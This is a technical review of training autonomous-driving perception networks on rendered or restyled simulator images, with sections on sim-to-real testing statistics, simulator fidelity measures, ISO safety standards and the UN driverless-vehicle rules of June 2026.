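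Such errors can cancel the benefit. The full restyling system improved both detection and segmentation, but restyling from the distance map alone lowered a detector's average precision from 35.1 with raw CARLA renders to 30.9, while raising a segmentation network's mean IoU from 32.4 to 37.4. Distance maps represent far-off regions poorly, so the restyler may have lost small, distant cars. Losing them would hurt detection much more than segmentation, because detection is scored by objects and segmentation by pixels. A team should therefore test restyled images on the task it cares about.

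Lu and colleagues checked the geometry by measuring the difference between depth estimates for the original and restyled videos. This can expose a missing car, but not a truck repainted as a bus of the same shape. A stricter check is to run a segmentation network trained on labelled photographs over the restyled images and have a person look at the regions where its confident predictions differ from the labels. For video, the person should also look for objects that change from frame to frame, since *DriveCtrl* reports that earlier video methods had trouble keeping scenes consistent.

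### The digital-twin study of October 2026

Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, measured how much restyling helps when simulated and real scenes match. They used MORAI SIM, a simulator with a digital twin (a virtual copy) of two South Korean districts, Sangam and Pangyo, including their roads, terrain and buildings. Three of the five authors worked on the study at MORAI, which makes the simulator.

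The team started with real, labelled recordings from a car with five cameras and a laser scanner. They selected the recordings that lay entirely inside the two districts, 134 for training and 34 for validation, and rebuilt each one in the simulator. They used satellite positioning to place the car on the virtual road. The software replaced every labelled car, bus and truck with a similar model from a library, matched first by size and then by appearance. To find where the laser scanner had been mounted, it moved a virtual scanner until the simulated boxes lined up with the real ones. After these steps, the corners of the virtual vehicles were an average of 57 centimetres from the labelled positions.

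This gave the team pairs of rendered images and photographs of the same moment, which most restyling projects lack. They used these pairs to train a restyling network. Its core was a frozen image diffusion model, guided by three added branches that took the rendered image, the distances and the classes as input. The training penalty gave extra weight to errors on vehicles, especially distant ones, which cover few pixels but are the hardest to detect.

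The team then trained FCOS3D, a detector that draws 3D boxes from a single camera image, on three versions of the same 134 recordings. Each version has about 24,000 frames. They tested the detector on 34 real recordings from inside the two districts and 66 from outside.

| Training images | mAP on real images |
|---|---|
| Raw simulation | 6.86 |
| Restyled simulation | 33.94 |
| Real | 37.59 |
| Real and restyled | 38.60 |

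Restyling closed 88% of the gap between raw simulation and real images. Since the layout was the same in all three versions, the 27-point gain must come almost entirely from appearance. Adding restyled copies to the real images gained only one point, but that gain is more believable because the team kept the amount of training constant by halving the number of passes through the larger set.

The detector trained on restyled images used no photographs, but the system that produced those images did. The team needed labelled recordings from the target districts to rebuild the scenes. The restyler had also trained on a real photograph of every moment it later repainted for the detector, so its images may partly reproduce those photographs. The result of 33.94 therefore shows that restyled copies can replace labelled photographs a team already has, which is less useful than replacing photographs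 it has yet to take.

A second experiment comes closer to that. The team restyled 241 new simulated drives that had no real counterpart, though they took place in the same two districts and partly on the same roads. The team then trained two multi-camera detectors, DETR3D and PETR, and tested them on real recordings from those districts.

| Training images | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|
| Restyled new drives | 29.4 | 34.4 |
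| Restyled new and rebuilt drives | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Real, from other districts | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| Real, from other districts, plus all restyled drives | 51.0 | 55.8 |
| Real, from the same districts | 48.8 | 55.2 |

Detectors trained only on the new drives scored about 60% as high as they did when trained on real images from the same districts. That is probably a better estimate of what a simulator adds than the 90% FCOS3D reached with rebuilt scenes, although the traffic in the new drives may also have been less typical. PETR scored slightly higher when trained on real images from other districts than on all the restyled images together.

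Training on real images from elsewhere plus all the restyled drives beat training on real images from the target districts, but the combined set had about 99,000 frames and the target set only 24,000. A detector trained on real images from both areas would have been a fairer comparison. The team also did not test the restyler on a district absent from its training data. The rebuilt scenes and the scores include only cars, buses and trucks, so the study provides no evidence about pedestrians or cyclists.

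### Frozen foundation models

A foundation model such as DINOv2, which learned from a huge collection of unlabelled photographs, already produces similar features for a car in sunshine and a car in rain. Training all the model's weights on game images may overwrite some of what it learned. Most recent methods therefore freeze the model and train only small added parts and a decoder that turns the features into classes.

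One common way to do this, called LoRA, leaves each large table of weights W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two narrow ones:

W = W₀ + B · A.

If W₀ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds about a million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they add 32,768 weights, or about 3% as many. SoRA, a refinement for segmentation, adjusts only the minor components of each table, because its developers found that the major ones hold the most general knowledge.

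Schwonberg and Gottschalk's survey shows how much the starting network matters. The table gives the best mean IoU in their summary for each type of network, averaged over Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas. The networks were trained on the game images, without any photographs from those three datasets.

| Network | Best average |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 48.0 |
| MiT-B5, the transformer in SegFormer | 57.8 |
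| DINOv2, adapted with SoRA | 68.3 |

The survey's full table also lists 59.7 for MiT-B5, from a method that first restyled the game images with a diffusion model. By contrast, the best result among methods using the same ResNet-101 had improved by only 0.9 points since early 2023.

Two newer systems combine DINOv2 with CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions. *Hierarchical Prompt Injector for Domain Generalization Segmentation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) reported an average of 70.6, from 74.1 on Cityscapes, 63.1 on BDD100K and 74.7 on Mapillary Vistas. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, October 2026) reported scores that average 68.6. Its system filters the frequencies of the frozen models' features instead of those of the image.

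Lin and colleagues had a language model write three short descriptions of each class, for instance of a vehicle's front, side and rear. CLIP converts these into features, and a small trained module compares them with each patch of the image. Where a description fits, the module adjusts the patch:

P′ = P + w · ΔP,

where P is the patch's original features, ΔP the suggested change and w a confidence between 0 and 1. The idea is that if a parked van hides the front of a car, the description of the rear can still match. Removing the module lowered the average from 70.6 to 68.6, while removing DINOv2 lowered it to 60.3. Most of the accuracy evidently comes from the pre-trained models.

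The choice of rendered images still matters. When Lin and colleagues trained the same system on SYNTHIA instead of the game, its average fell to 52.7. Schwonberg and Gottschalk found a similar drop across many methods, which they suggest is due to SYNTHIA's smaller size, different viewpoints and poorer rendering.

The most encouraging result for rendered images is that training on them worked nearly as well as training on photographs from another real dataset. Lin and colleagues' system scored 66.0 on BDD100K and 79.4 on Mapillary Vistas after training on labelled Cityscapes photographs, 2.9 and 4.8 points more than after training on the game. The game set has more than eight times as many images, but labelling extra game images takes little work. A company would still have to fit two large networks into a car's computer, or use them to train a smaller network.

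### "Trained only on synthetic data"

Such systems use only synthetic driving labels, but their training also includes real photographs. CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on enormous numbers of photographs, which may well include streets like those in the test sets. Even the older ResNet-101 networks, including the one that scored 37.1, began with weights trained on the everyday photographs of ImageNet. Researchers often describe these systems as trained only on synthetic data, but "trained with synthetic labels only" would be accurate, and the labels are what matter to a team that wants to save annotation work.

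Bai and colleagues note that foundation models carry preferences from their pre-training data, and Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that models trained on colour images may suit thermal cameras poorly. A good score on daytime streets therefore may not carry over to an unusual sensor, from which the foundation model may have seen no real images.

Target labels can also influence a system that never trains on them, if researchers use the labelled test photographs to choose its settings. Lin and colleagues tried six positions for their module and two, three or four descriptions per class, and scored the variants on the same three datasets they used for their main result. Eisenhardt and colleagues also compared their design choices on the test datasets.

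The effect of each choice is probably small. In Eisenhardt and colleagues' repeated runs, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.9 points. With a standard deviation of 0.5, picking the best of six equally good settings raises the score by about 0.6 points by chance. That is small next to the 20-point gap between ResNet-101 and DINOv2, but it is nearly half of the 1.3 points by which Cheon and colleagues beat the next best method on Cityscapes. The gains from several such choices can also add up.

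Fan and colleagues avoided the problem for one decision by choosing their starting weights with held-out game images. But the weights that do best on game images may not do best on photographs. A separate set of labelled validation photographs, like the one in the ratio sweep, solves this, though the hours spent labelling it should count toward the annotation budget.

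## Testing a perception system that learned from rendered images

Once a team has settled on a training method, it freezes the network's weights and tests the result, which engineers call the system under test. A simulator can help here too, because it can stage and label thousands of near-collisions overnight. But if the test images come from the same renderer as the training images, they leave out the same things.

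### One renderer for training and testing

If a renderer draws wet asphalt darker than dry asphalt but without reflections, its images contain no reflected headlamps. A network trained on them may mistake the reflection of a car's headlamps on a real wet road for a second car below the first. A test in the same renderer can't reveal this fault, because the test roads don't reflect either. Running another 100,000 scenes would make the score more precise but still wouldn't reveal the fault.

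The network may also rely on a clue that exists only in the simulator, such as slightly crisper edges around pedestrians. A high score on rendered streets therefore doesn't show that the network can find pedestrians on real ones.

A network trained on rendered images may score well on a rendered test partly because it is familiar with the renderer. Running a network trained on photographs through the same test, as Wrenninge and Unger did with Synscapes, helps to check this. If the photograph-trained network does worse than the render-trained one on rendered streets but better on real ones, familiarity with the renderer probably explains part of the render-trained network's score. Testing in a second renderer also helps, but both renderers may leave out the same things, such as reflections. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*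 that simulators can agree with each other without matching reality, and that tests with the same modelling errors are not independent evidence.

### False confidence and false alarms

A simulated test can miss a failure that occurs in reality, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, or produce a failure that doesn't, which they call a false alarm. False alarms waste engineers' time, and false confidence can put a dangerous car on the road.

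A simulated test can miss real failures and produce false ones even when its failure rate matches the real one. Suppose a team rebuilds 100 real scenes in its simulator and runs the same pedestrian detector on both versions. The detector fails in 10 of the real scenes and 10 of the rendered ones, but only four scenes cause failures in both versions. The simulated test has therefore missed six real failures and produced six false ones.

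| | Fails in real scene | Passes in real scene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in rendered scene | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Passes in rendered scene | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The detector fails in 10% of scenes in both the real and simulated versions, but the simulator found only four of the 10 real failures and raised six false alarms. The real and simulated results match in 88 scenes, which is fewer than the 90 that would match with a useless simulator in which the detector always passes.

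The rendered test still helps engineers choose which scenes to check on a real road. Of the scenes that failed in the simulator, 40% also failed in reality, compared with about 7% of those that passed. An engineer who checks the 10 rendered failures will find four real ones, compared with an average of one in 10 scenes picked at random.

Ten real failures are too few to judge a simulator, however, because the 95% confidence interval for the share it reveals runs from about 12% to 74%. Estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes around 100 real failures, which means 1,000 matched scenes at this failure rate. Choosing difficult scenes reduces the number of scenes needed, but the result then applies only to difficult scenes.

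*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) made such a comparison for cameras that look into the car. The researchers rebuilt 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle, using three people, a doll for the baby and real objects such as a phone and a suitcase. A prototype from BMW then reported 12 features of each scene, including whether the driver wore a seat belt. In 89% of cases, its answers were right on both the rendered and the real image, or wrong on both. The researchers call this high agreement and regard simulation as a reliable proxy in early testing. But most of the prototype's answers were probably right anyway, so the figure has the same weakness as the result from the 88 scenes above and is less informative than the four separate counts.

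The scenes also have to match in content. Two videos of a car cutting in may differ in speed, distance and road shape, and a model may then do worse on one for reasons unrelated to rendering. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, therefore staged the same two dangerous events in synthetic video, in the CARLA simulator, and on a closed proving ground. They tested three models that describe a scene and plan a path through it. The average score was 0.259 on the synthetic videos, 0.291 in CARLA and 0.325 on the proving ground, but for the car cutting in, the models did best in CARLA. Two events are too few for the ranking to mean much, but the results show that a team can't assume real scenes are always harder or always easier than simulated ones.

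### What real test data must show

A team that wants to know how often its detector misses pedestrians has to count encounters on real roads. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

To support a bound of 1 in 10,000, the detector must complete about 30,000 encounters without a miss. If it misses one pedestrian, the team can't discard that drive and restart the count. The bound rises to about 4.7 / n, so the team needs about 47,000 encounters in total, with no further miss.

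The formula uses the number of encounters, and consecutive frames of the same pedestrian belong to one encounter. At 20 frames a second, a pedestrian who stays in view for five seconds fills 100 frames. A test set of 30,000 frames may therefore contain only 300 pedestrians, and 300 encounters without a miss give a bound of 1 in 100 on the miss rate. Encounters with different people may not be independent either. Images of fifty spectators leaving a stadium on one foggy evening share the fog, the street lighting and any dirt on the lens.

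The team also has to decide what counts as a miss, since a detector that loses a pedestrian for one frame may do no harm. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* offers a useful criterion, which it applies to stop signs. The detectors must be confident of the sign before the car reaches its stopping distance, and must stay confident from then on. The stopping distance in metres is

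d = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, this gives about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and about 50 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The study used the dry distance even for its rainy scenes, so a sign that the detectors recognised at 30 metres in the rain passed the test, although the car might not have stopped in time. A team that adopts the criterion should adjust the distance to the road surface.

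The 3/n rule also assumes a constant miss rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that constant-rate models describe a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions, but companies typically update their vehicles during road testing. An overall bound also doesn't necessarily hold for every group of people or every kind of weather. If only 900 of the 30,000 encounters were on unlit roads, the bound for unlit roads is 1 in 300.

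Finally, the team needs a record of every pedestrian the car met, including those the detector missed. If the detector also drafted the test labels, the pedestrians it missed could go uncounted. A different model may miss the same pedestrians, so people should check at least a random sample of the video, preferably alongside the laser scans.

### Searching for failures and estimating rates

Rendered encounters can't make up for a shortage of real ones. A detector that passes 30,000 rendered encounters has a low miss rate in the simulator, but in the example above, almost 7% of the scenes that passed in the simulator failed in reality. Testing more rendered scenes would not give a better measurement of that percentage.

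Even with a perfect renderer, tests would give the wrong failure rate if engineers chose scenes to provoke failures. In the in-car study, the BMW prototype got at least one feature wrong in 30.0% of cases when scenes were drawn at random, and in 61.7% when a search program used earlier results to choose harder scenes. The model and the range of possible scenes were the same, so the difference came from how the scenes were chosen, and neither percentage describes how often the prototype would fail in ordinary use.

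Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, trace this distinction to older work on software. Debug testing looks for faults to fix. Operational testing estimates reliability, and for that the testers must draw cases as often as they occur in use, or correct for the difference. With scenes sorted into groups, the correction is

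θ = w₁ · p₁ + w₂ · p₂ + …,

where θ is the failure rate on the road, w the share of real encounters in each group and p the failure rate within it. Say a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 1.05%. If only 10% of real encounters happen at night, the rate on the road is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%.

The same weights matter when engineers decide what to fix. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of IBM software in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. A search of rendered scenes could likewise find hundreds of strange failures whose repair would hardly change the miss rate, so the number of failures found is a poor measure of progress. A rare failure may still deserve attention if it could kill someone. Zhao and colleagues conclude that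 neither kind of testing is always better at improving safety.

### The October 2026 mapping of 235 studies

Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications since 2018 and classified them. The studies measure the gap between simulated driving tests and reality or try to reduce it.

Of the 235 studies, 179 aim to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and the other 56 only measure it. The most common subjects are the realism of traffic and scenarios (109 studies) and perception (105 studies, including 56 on cameras alone), and some studies cover both. Nearly all the studies (222) report a procedure for measuring the gap or checking a remedy, and 132 make direct or matched comparisons between the two.

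Lambertenghi and colleagues group the main metrics into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use metrics from at least two families, nine from at least three, and three from all four.

A difference between simulated and real images may or may not change the outcome of a test. If simulated fog is slightly too thin, a detector may find a pedestrian 0.4 seconds earlier than it would in real fog. At 50 km/h, the car travels 5.6 metres in that time. The difference is harmless if the pedestrian is 100 metres away, but near the stopping distance, the simulated car may stop safely where a real one would hit the pedestrian. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by measuring image similarity alone, nor can they trace the changed outcome to the fog if they record only collisions.

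*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined both perception and behaviour. Pure simulation produced large perception gaps, especially for the camera, and these contributed to driving failures. Mixed reality, which combines physical driving with virtual objects, came closer to the real results for both perception and behaviour.

The figure of 61 is not a count of good studies. Researchers who compare models of a laser scanner have little reason to report steering, and a study can use all four families without connecting them. Lambertenghi and colleagues say their data can't show how many studies trace a flaw in the simulation through to a changed verdict. They searched only one bibliographic database, and for most of the selection only one reviewer assessed each paper. They sensibly ask for shared benchmarks that report the full table of passes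 and failures for paired runs. Outsiders could rarely compile such a table now, because 188 of the 235 studies report no public code, data or other material.

### Same output, different evidence

Matching outputs can also be misleading, because the model may produce them for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, imagine a model that steers 20 degrees to the left in both a real scene and its synthetic copy, but reacts to a pedestrian in the real scene and to a road sign in the copy. An engineer who moved the pedestrian in the copy would learn nothing about how the model responds to pedestrians.

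The group examined how often outputs and evidence part ways in a follow-up study of November 2026, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026). "Mechanism parity" means that a model relies on the same parts of the scene in both images. To find those parts, a program searches for a small change to the image that shifts the model's output by a set amount. It begins with the original image x and adjusts a copy x′ to minimise

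J = (s(x′) − s_target)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′).

Here s is a single number summarizing the model's output, such as the steering value, and s_target differs from the original output by 0.1. The term weighted by w penalizes large pixel changes, and the TV term, weighted by λ, penalizes speckled ones. The pixels that change most are the ones that most affect the output.

The program averages the changes within each cell of a 16-by-16 grid, which gives a map M of the deciding regions. It then compares the maps for the real and synthetic images:

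D = (1/256) · Σ (M_real − M_synthetic)².

The researchers call this measure decisive-feature fidelity, although a lower value means a closer match.

The study used 96 photographs from three KITTI drives and the matching frames of Virtual KITTI 2, which copies those drives. Ten diffusion networks, trained to imitate the Virtual KITTI images, redrew each virtual scene from its class map, so the synthetic test images were generated rather than rendered. The study tested three fixed models, one that predicts a steering angle, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. With 96 scenes, ten networks and three models, there were 2,880 comparisons.

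If matching outputs guaranteed matching evidence, D would fall as output agreement rose, and the rank correlation between the two would be close to −1. A correlation of 0 means no relation. The last column of the table gives the correlation between D and a version of D calculated by another method, on two further drives.

| Model | Average output agreement (0 to 1) | Correlation of output agreement with D (95% interval) | Correlation between two versions of D |
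|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.32 | +0.22 (+0.10 to +0.34) | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | 0.45 | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | 0.12 | −0.09 (−0.19 to +0.02) | 0.11 |

For all three models, output agreement poorly predicted how closely the deciding regions matched, and for steering the weak correlation was in the opposite direction from the one expected. On 60 pairs from the two further drives, the correlations were all between −0.08 and 0. Similarity in appearance predicted the match no better, except for the drivable-area model. On the further drives, that model's maps tended to be closer for images that looked more like their Virtual KITTI targets, with a correlation of −0.41.

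Safaei and colleagues also found 426 cases, 14.8% of the total, that combined a good score for looks and output with a poor match between the deciding regions. Their cut-offs depend on ranks and would have produced 13.5% even if the two scores had been unrelated. The cases are useful as a list of scenes to inspect, but they don't show that one synthetic image in seven is dangerously misleading.

A weak correlation could also mean that D measures nothing, so the researchers planted a fault. They trained one copy of the steering model to read the answer from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image. A second copy saw the same patches during training, but their brightness was meaningless, so it still had to use the road. On 60 new frames, both copies agreed equally well with the original model's output, but their maps differed. The patch's share of the map was 3.5 times what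 would be expected by chance for the copy that relied on it, and 0.7 times for the other. D, measured against the original model, was about twice as high for the copy that relied on the patch. A similar experiment with the other two models didn't work.

The researchers acknowledge most of the study's other limits. Its pairs come from a handful of drives in one dataset and show single frames from one camera. The two methods of calculating D agreed well only for the drivable area. For steering and lane lines, noise in the maps may explain some of the weak correlation, so the drivable-area result is the most trustworthy of the three. Three of the 10 generators produced visibly broken images, but leaving them out did not strengthen the correlation for the drivable area or lane lines.

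The outputs themselves rarely matched closely, as the low averages in the table show. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about a good simulator whose images produce nearly the same outputs as photographs, and it didn't test ordinary rendering. *Quantifying Fidelity* had reported that tuning a generator to reduce D made its images better substitutes, but in the November study, none of the generators trained this way was significantly better than the plain one.

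Safaei and colleagues therefore recommend treating a large difference between the maps as a reason to distrust a synthetic scene or examine it by hand, and a small one as removing a single concern, not as proof of safety. The check is quick once a team has matched pairs, taking about a second per image on a data-centre graphics card. It doesn't suit scenes that an engineer has changed on purpose, such as by adding fog, because the model may then rightly rely on different parts of the image.

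### A test plan

For a pedestrian detector trained mostly on rendered images, a team could divide the work like this.

| Task | Scenes | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for failures | Rendered, preferably with a second renderer | A list of suspected weaknesses, but no failure rate |
| Varying one factor | Rendered | Which conditions to test on real roads |
| Checking the simulator | Matched real and rendered | The share of real failures it finds, and its false alarms |
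| Confirming failures | Real, staged on a proving ground | Whether a suspected weakness exists |
| Estimating the miss rate | Real, recorded in ordinary driving | An upper bound per encounter |

Before any of this, the team defines what counts as a miss and sets aside real drives that were not used in training, restyling or choosing settings. It then rebuilds some of these drives in the simulator and fills in the four-way table. If tests in the simulator reveal only four of 10 real failures, as in the earlier example, the team knows that passing a rendered test is weak evidence that the system will work on real roads. The team can also compare the deciding regions in each real drive and its rebuilt version, and manually inspect scenes where the outputs match but the maps differ.

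A search for failures can cover anything the simulator can draw, such as children stepping out from behind vans, dark coats and low sun. Testers should group similar failures, because 500 failures involving the same dark coat count as one suspected weakness.

In a simulator, an engineer can find the cause of a failure by repeating the scene and changing one thing at a time, which is almost impossible on a real road. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* began with 972 simulated combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and objects near or in front of a stop sign. Fog and a low sun degraded perception the most. The researchers then made a much smaller set of recordings with a real vehicle, and perception again got worse in difficult conditions. This confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. If a detector fails in the simulator at 60% fog density,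 the team still has to find out what real-world visibility that corresponds to.

Real tests are slow and expensive, so Feng and colleagues see them mainly as confirmation after screening. But confirming only the rendered failures would be a mistake. In the earlier example, restaging the 10 failures would expose the six false alarms but miss the six hidden failures, which are among the 90 scenes that passed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden failure, the team must restage about 35 of those 90 scenes, chosen at random. If the budget doesn't cover that many, the team can start with conditions that the simulator is known to draw badly, such as wet roads at night, as long as it doesn't treat the result as a random sample.

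The team measures the miss rate last, and this takes the most driving. At 20 pedestrian encounters an hour, 30,000 encounters take 1,500 hours, and a regulator may ask for more than a bound on misses. Recording all the sensor data is useful because the team can replay the encounters through a later version of the detector. A replay shows whether the new version finds the same pedestrians, but it can't show how a different braking decision would have changed the view. If the team uses the recordings to choose between several versions, it needs new drives to establish the final bound.

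## Making the safety argument

Before a car goes on sale, its maker has to explain in a safety case why its test results are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the car's pedestrian detector learned mostly from rendered images, the safety case has to include evidence that this training carries over to real streets. Industry standards and new UN rules shape the safety case, but the company has to find that evidence itself.

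### Three standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a document for each of three problems that could make a car fail to brake for a woman in a dark coat. A memory fault may corrupt the network's weights. Every part may work as built, but the coat may hardly stand out against an unlit road. Or the training images may contain no dark coats.

ISO 26262 (2018) deals with faults in hardware and software. Engineers identify the hazards, classify their risk and derive safety requirements from them. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW applied and extended such standards for a system that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. They point out that ISO 26262 takes the intended behaviour as given. If nobody has specified that the car should slow down for potholes, hitting one at speed doesn't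 count as a malfunction. The standard also calls for engineers to fix every error they find. This doesn't suit perception, because if a detector must find every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre, thorough testing will always turn up violations.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but does not perceive or decide well enough. The dark coat is one example, and reflections on a wet road that confuse a network trained without them are another. Engineers search for scenarios that cause such failures and improve the system, and they continue this work after release with data from the road. For self-driving cars, the standard suggests setting an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and deriving the required performance of each component from it. Werling and colleagues find the standard vague on how to do this.

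A simple version of that calculation shows why it matters. Say a car meets 20 pedestrians an hour, would hit one in 100 of them if it didn't react, and has a camera that misses one in 10,000. If nothing else makes it brake, it hits a pedestrian on average once every

1 / (20 × 0.01 × 0.0001) = 50,000 hours.

At a miss rate that takes 30,000 flawless real encounters to demonstrate, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would have one miss every five days. That rate is still far too high for a car that relies on its camera alone.

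ISO/PAS 8800 adapts two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to machine learning and shifts attention from program code to data and tools. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that someone has already worked out the error rate the AI component must achieve. Their paper promotes a framework for filling gaps in the standards, so they have some incentive to find them. But *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) also considers the two older standards insufficient for highly automated cars.

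### Sensors that fail together

Several sensors can achieve a low miss rate together even if none of them does so alone. Werling and colleagues give the example of a camera, a lidar and a radar that trigger the brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimate their miss rates as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

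p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1 in 91,000. Supporting the same figure by testing the whole car would take roughly 100,000 successful stops, so the calculation reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

The researchers assume independence for a first analysis because the sensors work on different physical principles. Rendered training data can undermine that assumption. If the camera and lidar networks both learned from the same virtual city, neither has been trained on anything the city lacks, such as a person lying in the road. If one encounter in 10,000 involves such a person and both networks miss him, this alone adds 0.0001 to the failure rate, raising it to about ten times the calculated rate. The 1,000 test encounters probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because there is a 90% chance that none includes such a person. A company that wants credit for independent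 sensors should therefore check which scenes and 3D models the networks' training sets share.

### Dataset properties

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, 2025) lists nine properties from ISO/PAS 8800 that a dataset should have: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. It also distinguishes verification, which compares a dataset with its written requirements, from validation, which examines whether the dataset serves its purpose in realistic conditions. Rendering makes verification much easier but helps little with validation.

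Accuracy and correctness concern whether the recorded values and labels are right. Rendering has a clear advantage over hand labelling here, but the team still has to check for the label errors described earlier.

Integrity means, roughly, that nobody has lost or altered the data. File checksums work equally well for renders and photographs. Rendered images are easier to trace, because the team can store each image's scene file, random seed and software version, then redraw the image for an auditor. If the detector fails on cyclists, an engineer can look up which bicycle models were in its training images. But the team has to keep the old renderer working, since a newer version may draw the same scene differently.

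Verifiability is the ability to check that the dataset meets its requirements. For example, the team might require at least 2,000 pedestrians on unlit roads, 30 to 60 metres from the camera and at least half visible. The team can check this with a database query if the images are rendered, whereas with photographs someone has to estimate how far away each pedestrian is and how much of them is hidden.

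Completeness means that the data cover the conditions the system will face, including dangerous ones. Abbaspour and colleagues give two examples of incomplete data, a dataset with few images of close obstacles and one without night scenes for a car that will drive at night. A team using a renderer can list five kinds of light, four kinds of weather, six distances, ten types of pedestrian and four degrees of concealment, which gives 4,800 combinations. With ten images of each, the team can check that it has all 48,000, but counting them won't reveal a condition missing from the list.

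Keeping the test set independent of the training set is harder than it looks, because the two must share no information that would inflate the score. Abbaspour and colleagues warn against dividing neighbouring video frames between the sets or recording both sets on the same streets. With rendered images, a new random seed produces a new street but may reuse the same people, cars and textures. If a generator has only 20 pedestrian models, the team has to reserve some of them for testing, along with some of the buildings and road layouts. Even then, the sets are not fully independent, because both come from the same renderer.

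Temporality concerns whether the data are up to date. When a new type of electric scooter appears, a team can model it and render thousands of examples within days, much faster than it could photograph them in traffic. But the team first has to notice the scooter, which requires observing real roads.

Representativeness, or resemblance to the conditions of use, is the hardest property to show. The team can match how often pedestrians appear at night if it has measured this on real drives. But scene files can't prove that rendered wet asphalt looks realistic enough for the detector. That evidence has to come from labelled photographs taken in the design domain.

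### The UN rules of June 2026

A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, write the regulation's contents into their national rules.

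A manufacturer must present a safety case showing that its system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the manufacturer's other main duties. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life cycle and sets out the organisation and procedures for controlling risk. Its test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. It must also monitor and report how its cars perform after release, and equip them to store safety-relevant data. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

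In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that summarises UN vehicle documents. This lets companies use new methods but leaves much to the judgment of whoever reviews the safety case.

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, objected in its comments on the draft that comparison with a "competent and careful human driver" is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that safety cases could become a formality in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, unless independent experts assess them. These concerns are reasonable for a detector trained on renders, because a company could fill a long safety case with excellent simulator scores.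 In a survey cited by Consumer Reports, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one.

Simulation counts as one of three sources of test evidence, alongside test tracks and real roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes provisions under which assessors check whether the three together cover the design domain well enough to support the safety case. The company making that case has to state its methods, metrics and targets for coverage. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence. The provisions it quotes include real-world testing, and a company has to drive on real roads to measure a miss rate there.

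### Test tools and training data

The credibility criteria apply to simulators used for testing. Neither the published summaries nor the provisions that Foretellix quotes include a separate duty for images used in training. The regulation could still contain one elsewhere, so a manufacturer should check the full text and its annexes. Even without such a duty, training data can come up indirectly, because the safety management system covers development and assessors may question any part of the safety case.

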